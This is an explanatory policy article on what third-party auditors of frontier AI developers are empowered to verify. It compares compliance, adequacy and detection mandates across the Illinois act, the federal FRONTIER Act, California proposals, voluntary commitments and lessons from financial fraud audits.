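# What a third-party AI auditor must be empowered and obliged to verify

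## What an audit mandate is and what it can ask

In a third-party audit of an AI company, an outside body examines the company and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. The audit mandate defines what the auditor must find out, what it may see, and what it must do with the result. These terms may be set by a statute (as in Illinois), a contract between the company and the auditor, or the company's own policy.

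The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws often set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations for training. Many of these companies publish a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how the company tests its models for catastrophic risks (such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks) and how it plans to limit them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies with such a document in May 2025.

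### The parties, and what outsiders cannot see

IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for audits of things other than company accounts, names four roles. The "responsible party" answers for the subject of the audit, the "practitioner" examines it, the "engaging party" hires the practitioner, and the "intended users" are the people expected to use the report. The audit must also have criteria to judge the subject against. In a voluntary AI audit, the developer is both the responsible party and the engaging party, and often it wrote the criteria too. The intended users are regulators, customers, rival developers and the public. A regulator can also set the mandate, receive the full report and act on it.

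*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why reading what a company publishes is not enough. Published test results rarely describe the exact conditions of the test, so a reader cannot tell whether they carry over to real use, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Some of the gaps are legitimate, because explaining in detail how a model might help someone build a weapon would help that person. A company may also use its riskiest system only internally, where no outsider can test it.

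According to Homewood and colleagues, some people inside the company, including the board, senior management and staff on other projects, also cannot see whether the people running the framework follow it. A chief executive who vouches for the company may therefore be repeating a belief that no one has checked.

### Compliance, adequacy and detection

People use the word "audit" for very different exercises. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, warns that loose terms feed mismatched expectations, and lists "determining conformity" with a requirement and "investigating adequacy" of safeguards as separate goals. A mandate for an AI developer needs one more goal on that list, because a company can conform to adequate rules on paper while something forbidden goes on out of sight. That leaves three questions a mandate can pose:

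- **Compliance audit:** did the company follow the stated rules, or its own written procedures?
- **Adequacy assessment:** are the company's rules and safeguards good enough to keep the risk acceptable?
- **Substantive detection:** is the harmful or forbidden activity itself taking place, including activity that the company has not disclosed?

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains the first two. Anthropic commits to a third-party review about once a year of whether it kept its main procedural commitments, and limits that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The policy also provides for outside experts to read Anthropic's risk reports and publish their view of the reasoning, including where they disagree, which is much closer to an adequacy assessment. This second review is mandatory only if the trust that oversees the company asks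 for it, or if a report covers a model past a high capability threshold and its public version leaves out information that matters.

Anthropic (2026) lists on its policy page the lapses it found in October 2024 when it reviewed the policy's first year, and they show what a compliance check tends to turn up. One round of model tests finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that these and the other lapses posed minimal risk. Weak tests matter more than late ones, which are clear breaches but barely matter, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. An auditor who checks only that the test took place on time would miss the weakness.

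Neither of Anthropic's outside reviews calls for a search for hidden activity. The company's plans for more capable models include one, which would use AI to analyse critical development work for, among other things, "concerning behavior by insiders", but Anthropic would run it itself.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared developers' commitments and found wide differences. G42, an Emirati company, scored highest on outside audit, at 90%, for committing to annual external audits of compliance and to expert advice on its assessments of capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic scored 75%, losing points for the same procedural limit. OpenAI, which scored 50%, had committed to outside testing of its security and safeguards but not to an audit of whether it followed its framework. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 10% each.

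Compliance is the popular choice for decent reasons. The standard is already written down, and the answer is close to a yes or a no. Homewood and colleagues also cite research in which employees did better work when they expected an audit, and sometimes told reviewers things they had kept from their managers. Adequacy is harder to judge because nobody has settled what "good enough" means, and Anthropic concedes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for reviewing risk reports. Detection is the most open-ended, because an auditor who finds nothing still can't fully show that nothing happened.

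### Misuse and diversion

A detection mandate would require the auditor to look mainly for two things, and what the auditor has to prove depends on which one it is looking for.

Misuse is the use of an AI system for harmful or prohibited ends, such as when a customer gets a public model to write the code for a ransomware attack. Brundage and colleagues define intentional misuse by the malicious actor and the harmful activity, and their examples include cyberattacks, weapons, fraud and disinformation. The actor can also be an insider, such as an engineer who uses a company tool with fewer restrictions than the public product to break into a former employer's network. Anthropic says a safety case for very capable AI would have to account for less restricted internal tools, and it wants controls that bind even the chief executive.

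Diversion is the movement of a controlled thing from its declared use to an undeclared one. In AI, the controlled things are model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), computing power and access to models. An employee who copies the weights onto a private server has diverted them. Whoever holds the copy can run the model without the filters and monitoring that the company applies to its public product. Computing power can be diverted without theft, for example when a team books chips for customer service and uses them to train an undisclosed model.

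The terms "diversion" and "misuse" come from nuclear inspection, where "misuse" has a narrower meaning, roughly undeclared production at a declared site. Under the broadest type of safeguards agreement, the IAEA, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, counts the removal of material from peaceful activities "for purposes unknown" as diversion. Its inspectors therefore don't have to prove that anyone was building a bomb. The same rule would help AI auditors a good deal, because they can learn from records that chips did undeclared work long before anyone knows what the work was for.

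### What a clean report is worth

Three further choices in the mandate determine how much a reader can conclude when the auditor reports no problem. These choices are easy to confuse with one another.

The first is whether the auditor must account for deliberate deception or only for error. A developer might miscount its safety tests by mistake, or it might delete the bad results to deceive the auditor. Rechecking the company's figures is often enough to catch an error, but catching deception requires evidence that the company did not prepare, because a competent liar will have made the figures agree. Brundage and colleagues base their AI Assurance Levels, a four-step scale of audit depth, largely on this difference. At the lowest level, auditors take what the company tells them largely at face value. At the next, an audit would still miss undisclosed training runs and "shadow" systems, even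 after months of work with internal documents and staff interviews.

A mandate can also specify the degree of confidence, for which IAASB recognises two levels. With reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, the company followed its framework." With limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong and reports in the negative, such as "nothing came to our attention that suggests the company departed from its framework." A hurried reader could confuse the two statements. *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from the British accountants' institute ICAEW, points out that even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because the risk of a wrong conclusion never drops to zero.

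A legislator who wants tougher audits but requires only a higher level of assurance will get more certain answers to the same questions. For example, reasonable assurance that a company held its safety meetings is very good evidence, but only about the meetings.

The last pair of terms, correctness and completeness, also comes from nuclear inspection. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it contains everything that it should. An auditor can test correctness by checking each entry. To test completeness, the auditor has to search beyond the declaration, and the company's own entries are a poor guide to where to search.

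### A fictional developer and its three verdicts

Larkfield, an invented company, owns 100,000 AI chips, offers three models to the public and keeps a fourth, more capable one for its own staff. As its published framework requires, it has tested every model for dangerous capabilities, obtained the safety officer's signature before anyone started using each one, and kept safeguards on the public models.

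Meanwhile, one team secretly runs the internal model, with its safeguards switched off, for an outside client. Larkfield's executives don't know about this. For the audit, they hand over a list of the company's models, chips, customers and computing jobs. Every entry is true, but the list omits the client and the team's jobs.

| Question in the mandate | What the auditor examines | Verdict on Larkfield |
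|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Test reports, signatures and release records, against the framework | Pass |
| Adequacy | The framework and the safeguards, against the risks | Not adequate: no control would stop staff from running the internal model without safeguards |
| Substantive detection | What the chips and models actually did, against what Larkfield declared | Undeclared use of the internal model for an outside client, provided the search reaches the team's jobs |

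The compliance auditor checks the records for all four models, finds the tests done and the signatures in place, and correctly reports that Larkfield followed its framework. The framework requires safeguards only on the public models and has no rule about whom staff may run the internal model for, so the secret work doesn't violate it. The auditor has been neither careless nor dishonest. Brundage and colleagues describe a closely related problem as "portfolio blindness", in which an audit accurately finds that a company's best-known system is well controlled but misleads because the company has a riskier system elsewhere.

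Even with a better framework, an honest auditor could wrongly pass Larkfield. Suppose the framework had required safeguards on every model, including internal ones, so that the team was in breach. The auditor would ask for usage logs, receive the ones Larkfield's managers know about, find the safeguards switched on in all of them, and report with limited assurance that nothing suggested a departure from the framework. Access rules can make this mistake more likely. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company worried about leaks can be selective about what it shares with a reviewer. That is sensible security, but it also lets the company decide what the reviewer will never see. They list a false sense of security among the dangers of these reviews, and a wrong pass would give Larkfield's customers that false sense of security.

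An adequacy assessor starts with the risk and then checks whether the rules address it. Larkfield's most capable model is its internal one, and a team can turn off that model's safeguards without anyone else finding out. A competent assessor should find this serious weakness by asking who can do what with the model, but would report it without knowing whether anyone had exploited it. Larkfield might promise to fix the weakness by next year, and the client would be served until then.

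The assessor can reach this verdict only by examining the internal model. Anthropic's risk reports, for example, cover all its public models, but they must cover an internal model only if the company has determined that it could pose certain risks well beyond those in earlier reports. An assessor who can review only a report with this scope relies on the company's judgement of which internal models matter.

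Only detection puts the client itself within the auditor's remit. The auditor compares what the 100,000 chips did with the jobs that Larkfield declared, finds work that matches no declared job, and traces it to the team. The finding is diversion of both computing power and access to the model. Whether it is also misuse depends on what the client was doing, which the auditor may never learn. If the mandate gives the auditor no right to see the chip records, the auditor may still report that "we found no undeclared activity", but this is weak evidence because the auditor could not compare the chips' work with the declared jobs.

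Error and deception are also hard to separate at Larkfield. The executives who signed the incomplete list made an honest mistake, but the team that kept its client off the books was deceiving both them and the auditor. An auditor who concludes from long interviews that management is sincere would be correct, but would still miss the team's deception.

The wording of the mandate determines whether that missing client counts as a fault in the list. IAASB's definition of a misstatement includes both omissions and false entries, intentional or not, but they are judged against the criteria. If the criteria are Larkfield's own procedures, leaving out the client is not a misstatement. If the mandate instead requires the company to declare every outside party for whom anyone runs its models, the same list contains a material misstatement, and the auditor has to plan for the possibility of finding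 it.

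## What current laws and agreements ask auditors to answer

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers, starting in January 2028. A bill before Congress would create a federal version of that audit and, for the very largest companies, a separate assessment of whether their safeguards are good enough. The other texts are voluntary schemes and proposals: a White House accord, a European code of practice, ideas from California and the companies' own policies. Most of them would have auditors check compliance, but they differ widely in what the auditor may see, who reads the report and what happens if the findings are bad.

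### Illinois: an audit of one section of the law

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026. He did so despite the Trump administration's opposition to any state law that regulates AI developers, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as strong. DLA Piper (2026) finds the law very similar to California's and New York's, except for the audit.

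The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but two of its duties begin a year later. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must have a frontier AI framework and must "annually retain a third party" to perform an audit. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because both duties begin on the same day, the first auditors may have only a short record of compliance with Illinois law to examine, although companies of this size already have to publish frameworks in California. The act sets no deadline for completing the audit.

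The subject of the audit is "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10, which requires a large developer to:

- write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, and review it every year;
- publish a report with each new model it releases, including summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments;
- send the state emergency agency a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months;
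- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

This is mainly a compliance audit. The framework must describe how the company approaches topics such as danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, but the act sets no minimum standard for any of them. If a company published a threshold so high that no model would ever reach it, and applied it faithfully, the auditor would have to report compliance. One of the ten required topics is how the company reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, but the company itself judges adequacy, and the auditor only confirms that the review followed the framework.

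The more natural reading of section 10 is that the audit covers the ban on false statements in subsection (f). The audit clause in subsection (d) applies to the whole section and makes no exception for (f). A developer's lawyer could argue that a prohibition isn't a "requirement", and no court has decided the point, but a duty not to mislead is a requirement in any ordinary sense of the word.

Verifying a developer's public claims would require an auditor to do much more than review paperwork. Suppose a developer announces that its newest model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons. The auditor could check compliance with the developer's framework by confirming that the company ran its tests, but checking the announcement would require seeing the results and judging whether the tests were strong enough to support the claim.

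The ban covers only statements, though, so a company that keeps quiet about a secret project hasn't broken it unless the omission makes something else the company said misleading. The ban also exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. The executives of the fictional Larkfield, who knew nothing of the team's secret client, could probably rely on that exemption.

### What the Illinois auditor sees and reports

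The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied". It must also describe and explain any "material deviations" and give any recommendations for improving the company's processes. The act defines neither phrase. In financial auditing, an error is material if it could change the decision of someone relying on the accounts. By that standard, the weak capability tests that Anthropic found in its 2024 review would probably count, and the three-day delay would not.

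The most open-ended item in the report is a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. To assess controls properly, an auditor has to ask what would happen if a team ignored them, which is close to asking whether a team could run a model in secret. But a less ambitious auditor could describe only the organisation chart. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but it doesn't specify limited or reasonable assurance, so two honest auditors could sign reports that give very different levels of assurance.

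To help readers judge the audit itself, the report also lists the people involved, any conflicts of interest and the procedures for managing them, the methods, and the kind of information reviewed. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the outcome.

The Illinois General Assembly's act gives the auditor a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. But the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor would argue that "materials" covers computer logs, but the word is harder to apply to staff interviews or hands-on use of a model. The act also doesn't specify who decides what is reasonably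 necessary when the auditor and developer disagree.

The finished report goes to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Officials who ask for access to the report also get a redacted version. Section 10 gives them no right to an unredacted one, but a later clause exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes. The developer keeps the full version for as long as it has a frontier model in use, plus five years.

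An auditor could therefore find something alarming and have no duty under the act to tell the state. The act's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but do not mention auditors.

The penalties fall on the developer. Only the attorney general can sue for them, seeking up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The maximum first fine is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for the audit rule. Violations include failing to have the audit done, making a false statement and failing to comply with the framework. Because the act doesn't limit that last violation to substantial noncompliance, an auditor could truthfully report substantial compliance while describing a lapse for which the state could still fine the company. The act sets no penalty for a careless auditor and gives auditors no protection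 from lawsuits.

### The federal compliance audit

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is a bill with two separate examinations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and a referral to two House committees.

Section 4 would require an annual compliance audit of large frontier developers, starting a year after the bill became law. Much of its wording matches the Illinois act almost exactly, including the phrase "substantially complied" and the provisions on material deviations, internal controls and payment. But the two differ in ways that matter to anyone drafting a mandate.

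The federal audit covers compliance with the developer's framework, a narrower subject than in Illinois, where the audit covers everything in section 10. The federal bill has its own ban on false statements, but it is outside the audit clause. The ban applies only to the reports that developers publish with new models, and only if the developer knew the statement was false.

Access is broader, since the auditor would get "timely access to all materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for the audit. This would let the auditor interview staff and give it a much stronger claim to examine the computers themselves. The developer could still impose the same restrictions on copying and note-taking as in Illinois.

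The framework would also have to meet minimum government requirements. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to issue them. If the requirements were demanding, a company could no longer pass the compliance audit by following weak rules of its own, so the audit would have some of the value of an adequacy assessment. Requirements that only repeated the bill's list of topics would make little difference.

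The fine would be up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a breach would count as a new violation, so a 90-day breach could cost $90 million. Under the redaction rules in section 4, the Under Secretary would also receive an unredacted copy of anything the developer published with redactions. That is hard to reconcile with the audit clause, which offers officials only a redacted report.

"Large" here instead means a company that had both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A lab that spent billions on models for its own use and sold almost nothing would therefore not have to be audited. Illinois has the same gap, with a higher revenue threshold.

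### The federal adequacy assessment

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act would require "very large" developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. These are developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months. The IVO would judge adequacy directly, by continuously assessing whether the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The assessment explicitly covers internal use.

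The bill defines an acceptable level of mitigation as one adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. It prescribes no formula, but the obvious way to apply the definition is to compare expected values. Suppose a model has $200 billion in expected benefits and a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $50 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is really 1 in 100, the expected loss is $500 billion and the model fails. An assessor would struggle to tell those two probabilities apart.

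Oddly, if a model's benefits already outweigh its risk, the definition also doesn't require the developer to add a safeguard, even one that would cut the chance of disaster by a factor of ten for $10 million. A regulator who wanted companies to take cheap precautions would need a different test, such as one requiring every safeguard that costs little compared with the risk it removes. The assessor also has to estimate the model's benefits, which is more a job for an economist than for a safety engineer.

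"Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon, certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. Because the harm must come from a single incident, many small frauds would not count, whatever their total cost.

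### Access, deadlines and referrals

An IVO would get the same broad access as the compliance auditor, and the developer would have less freedom to restrict it. Security rules must be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If the developer limits access in any material way, the assessment report must describe the limit. This is useful because readers can then discount a clean result from an assessor who saw too little.

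At least every six months, the IVO must send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot redact it first. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations, and the IVO has seven days to give its opinion on whether those steps are adequate. By day 30, the developer must publish a redacted version of the assessment and send the Under Secretary its own report, including the IVO's opinion and the IVO's finding on whether the company conformed to its framework. Federal officials can see the supporting materials on request and can challenge redactions they consider too broad.

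A lot can change at an AI company in six months, so the bill provides two ways to get updates sooner. The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a finding or to check a company after a serious incident. The IVO must also send a supplementary report within seven days of concluding that an earlier clean finding no longer holds, that its earlier recommendations would no longer be enough, or that something the developer told the government is no longer accurate or is materially misleading.

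If the IVO determines that a model falls short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and violating an order would cost up to $10 million per day. For other breaches of section 5, the IVO may choose to refer the developer to the attorney general.

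Between "inadequate" and "imminent" there is a large gap. Suppose an IVO reports that a company protects its weights too weakly, and the company replies that it will fix the problem next year. The IVO can state that next year is too late, and the public can read a redacted version of the report. But section 5 contains no duty to carry out the recommendations. Its fines are for procedural failures, such as refusing access or missing a report, and for misrepresentations in the developer's own report. (The rules for IVOs must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but the bill doesn't explain whose action that means.)

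### What happens to an assessor that gets it wrong

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence after finding that models the IVO verified have failed to achieve acceptable levels of mitigation. The IVO can keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the failure occurred because the developer did not make them. Other grounds for revocation include a misleading plan, loss of independence and obsolete methods.

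This makes the assessor responsible for results, which neither compliance audit does. It also gives the IVO a reason to protect itself by recommending every fix it can think of, and a list of 80 recommendations is little help to a regulator trying to find the two that matter. The clause applies to models that the IVO "verified", so if a developer hid a model and it failed, the IVO wouldn't obviously lose its licence. The IVO therefore has much more reason to work carefully on declared models than to look for undeclared ones.

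Revocation is nearly the only penalty an IVO would face. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The sole exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The IVO would therefore owe nothing for negligence, and nothing for property losses even if its wrongdoing was deliberate. This immunity doesn't extend to the compliance auditors in section 4. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but section 5 sets no fine for doing so.

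The bill's liability shield is broader than it needs to be. Some protection is reasonable, because the losses from a catastrophe could far exceed what any audit firm or its insurer could pay, and competent firms might otherwise refuse the work. But a cap on damages would also limit the firms' exposure, and negligent firms would still be liable up to the cap.

### The argument over the federal bill

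Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the licensed-verifier model, argues that fixed rules can't keep up with AI. It praises the bill for setting one public standard while letting competing organisations improve their methods, with the threat of revocation for those whose work fails in practice. It mainly asks for powers to act "upstream", so that the government can push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* makes a similar complaint in the heading "We can see a lot, but still only act on large events". The text of section 5 supports both criticisms.

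The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* collects praise from nine organisations for an AI safety bill she sponsors. A sponsor's press release is a poor guide to the balance of opinion, but several supporters also have reservations. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", but adds that it still has flaws and looks hard to pass. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment expects it to give the government real insight into how labs use models internally. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants clearer auditing provisions, and wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

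Section 9 of the bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in third-party auditing, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the clause targets. A developer that was "large" but not "very large" could then undergo a federal audit, which doesn't cover false statements, in place of the Illinois audit, which does. The Illinois act already lets the state accept compliance with a designated federal law instead, but only if that law requires audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires.

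Industry groups want one national rule. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, warned at a December panel that differing state requirements are costly, especially for smaller businesses. CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA, on its own assumptions, attributes to faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate is weak evidence about the cost of auditing a handful of frontier developers.

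Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, on the other side of that panel, objected to a three-year bar on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The three-year term appears to come from a different part of the package. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) places it in a title on how companies build models, which was part of the longer draft from which the sponsors split off the FRONTIER Act.

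Trahan has since moved towards the critics' position. On 19 November she outlined a revision that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), it would also expand independent verification and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, which would close the gap between "inadequate" and "imminent". She had not released the full text by the end of November.

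The bill has not become law, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The November revision is therefore a better guide to what comes next than the July text, though President Trump could still veto it.

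### California's proposals

California has also explored the licensed-verifier idea. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have the state attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. An organisation seeking designation would have to present a plan that ensured acceptable mitigation of risk, so this is an adequacy assessment like section 5 of the federal bill. But developers would choose whether to take part, and those with certified models would gain a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage caused by those models.

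SB 813 in that form would shield the developer, while the FRONTIER Act shields the assessor and leaves the developer open to suit. If certification protects a developer from lawsuits by people it has harmed, the developer has a strong reason to seek the most lenient certifier, and the state has to supervise certifiers well enough to counter that incentive.

AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would regulate AI auditors by requiring them to enrol with a state agency and giving the public a way to report their misconduct. Such a register could support any mandate, but the bill doesn't specify what auditors must look for, so it includes none of the three questions.

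In November 2026 California published broad recommendations for AI safety legislation. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that they include safety and security standards, ongoing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. The recommendations are advice to legislators and do not bind developers.

### Voluntary promises

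In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and largely about measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. An auditor assessing safety could be answering any of the three questions. A company could claim to have kept its word whether it hired a firm to confirm that it held its safety meetings or invited one to search its data centres. Nat Purser of AVERI, which supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

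The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is also voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter commits them to having qualified, independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

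Unlike an auditor, who examines a company, these evaluators examine a model. They might discover that it can help with a cyberattack, which is valuable evidence for an adequacy assessment. But they see the model that the company provides, and have no mandate to ask what other models exist or whether the safety team's advice reached the chief executive. The code's access terms are suited to evaluating models, and cover things like testing time, computing power and, where necessary, versions of the model with fewer safeguards. The evaluators' reports go to the EU's AI Office with the company's own report on the model.

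Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of a company setting its own audit mandate. Both the October 2024 and July 2026 versions promise a yearly review of procedure. Anthropic added outside reviews of risk reports after October 2024 without changing that promise.

A promise like this has legal force. DLA Piper notes that the laws of California, New York and Illinois all require covered developers to comply with their published frameworks. If a company's framework promised an outside search for undeclared computing jobs, the company would have to allow the search, even though no legislature has required one. But the company can delete the promise. In Illinois it would then have 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification.

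### The search that no text requires

| Text and status in December 2026 | Question | Auditor's access | Who gets the report | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act: law, audits from 2028 | Compliance, including the ban on false statements | Materials reasonably necessary | Developer; officials and public get redacted copies | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
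| FRONTIER Act, section 4: bill | Compliance with the framework | Materials, records, staff and systems | Developer; public gets a redacted copy | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5: bill | Adequacy, plus a finding on compliance | As in section 4, with fewer restrictions | Government and developer together; public gets a redacted copy | Daily fines for procedural breaches; emergency orders; licence loss for the IVO |
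| California SB 813: 2025 proposal | Adequacy | Depends on the certifier's plan | Depends on the certifier's plan | Legal defence for certified developers |
| White House accord: voluntary | Open ("assess safety") | No terms reported | No terms reported | None reported |
| EU code: voluntary | Model risks, as evidence on adequacy | Models and testing resources | EU AI Office | Fines come from the AI Act, not the code |
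| Anthropic policy: company promise | Compliance, with some reviews of adequacy | Set by Anthropic | Anthropic; reviewers of risk reports publish their views | State laws on following frameworks |

No audit clause in the Illinois act or the FRONTIER Act expressly requires anyone to search for undeclared models, training runs or computing jobs, though a determined auditor could find some support in the wording for doing so. Both texts require the framework to cover the developer's frontier models, so a company that left one out would be in breach, and a careful auditor would ask how the company knows its list is complete. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights. In Illinois this expressly includes unauthorised transfers by insiders, so an auditor there would have reason to check whether the company follows its own rules against diversion.

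However, neither text requires the developer to give the auditor a list of its models. Both require large developers to register, but the registration covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. Public reports on individual models are due only when a developer makes a model available to outsiders, which leaves out models it uses only internally. Neither text requires a record of what the company's chips were doing. An auditor who wanted to check for undisclosed work would therefore have no declaration to check against, and would have to persuade the developer that the search was "reasonably necessary" to an audit of something else.

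## What audits of procedures have caught and missed

Legislators who choose compliance audits for AI developers are adopting a method that other industries have used for decades, with mixed results. Financial auditors, medical device certifiers and privacy assessors have all approved companies that were in the middle of a scandal. Some would have needed a different mandate to find the problem, while others had the duty and the access to find it but did the job badly.

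### What financial auditors owe the public on fraud

A financial audit checks a company's accounts against accounting rules, so it is broadly a compliance audit, but its mandate explicitly covers deliberate deception. AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 240* (2025), the Australian version of the international standard on fraud, requires the auditor to seek reasonable assurance that the accounts as a whole are free of material misstatement due to fraud. The PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, imposes the same basic duty.

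The duty covers only frauds that make the accounts materially wrong, so the auditor of a company with billions in revenue doesn't have to find a manager who steals $50,000. AUASB acknowledges that executives are especially hard to catch, because they can alter the records or override the controls that restrain other employees.

The international standard, ISA 240, is about to become stricter. According to IAASB's *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), the revised version applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so for companies with calendar-year accounts it will first apply to the 2027 audit. Auditors will have to learn how the company's whistleblower programme works, stay alert for signs of fraud throughout the audit, and understand every suspected fraud they come across. They can then drop only those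 that are clearly inconsequential. FRC's *ISA (UK) 240*, the British version, has the same start date.

IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) recounts that some respondents to the draft asked the board to state that auditors are not responsible for detecting fraud. The board refused, because an auditor can't give assurance that accounts are free of material fraud without trying to detect it.

The board also deleted a sentence that said auditors "may accept records and documents as genuine" unless they had reason to think otherwise. Accounting firms objected that people might think the deletion expanded auditors' duties, while regulators wanted the same idea removed from a related standard. Auditors still don't have to design tests specifically to find forgeries, but they do have to investigate if something makes them believe a document is fake.

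The IAASB also declined to require a "suspicious mindset". It wanted to keep the financial audit distinct from the forensic audit, in which investigators look for wrongdoing from the start. Unlike auditors, investigators may also have legal powers to seize documents and interrogate people.

Much of the public expects more than this. Accountants call the difference between what people think an audit does and what auditors have to do the "expectation gap". *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) quotes the head of a large accounting firm, who complained that investors treat an audit as assurance of a company's financial health, when it only attests to the accuracy of the accounts, "based on information that the company itself provides".

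The gap between what an audit covers and what people think it covers could easily be wider for AI. Investors have had about a century to learn what a financial audit covers, and many still get it wrong. A customer who sees "independently audited" next to a model's name will probably assume that someone checked whether the model was safe, even if the auditor looked only at paperwork.

### How often auditors find fraud

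The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, collects cases that its members have worked on. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) reports on its latest collection of 2,402 cases. Although 83% of the victims had external audits of their accounts, external auditors were the first to detect only 2% of the frauds. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees.

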